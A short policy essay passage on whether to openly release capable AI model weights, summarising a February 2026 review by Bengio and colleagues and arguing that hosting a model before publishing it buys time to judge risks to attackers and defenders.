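Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations about open release. They weigh the fact that safeguards can be removed and a release can't be undone against the benefits for research, smaller languages and people who can't afford to train their own model. They write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept. They want developers to evaluate the risks before releasing a model, including what attackers could do after fine-tuning it, to avoid catastrophic harm.

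Supporters of open release could reply that this has little bearing on the models now in dispute. Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, and that model is capable enough to be both dangerous and useful for defence. They recognise that the same abilities can help or harm, and that estimating the effect of a release is complex and depends on context. But they discuss marginal risk mainly as an increase, so a developer following their advice would also need to estimate how much the release would help defenders.

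A developer that hosts a model first can still publish it later, when it knows more about both attackers and defenders. If the risk estimates are poor and the possible harm is catastrophic, this is a reason to host first, even for someone who thinks publishing would probably reduce risk. The reason weakens the longer the developer waits, because defenders go without whatever protection the model would have given them, and another company may publish an equivalent model in the meantime.
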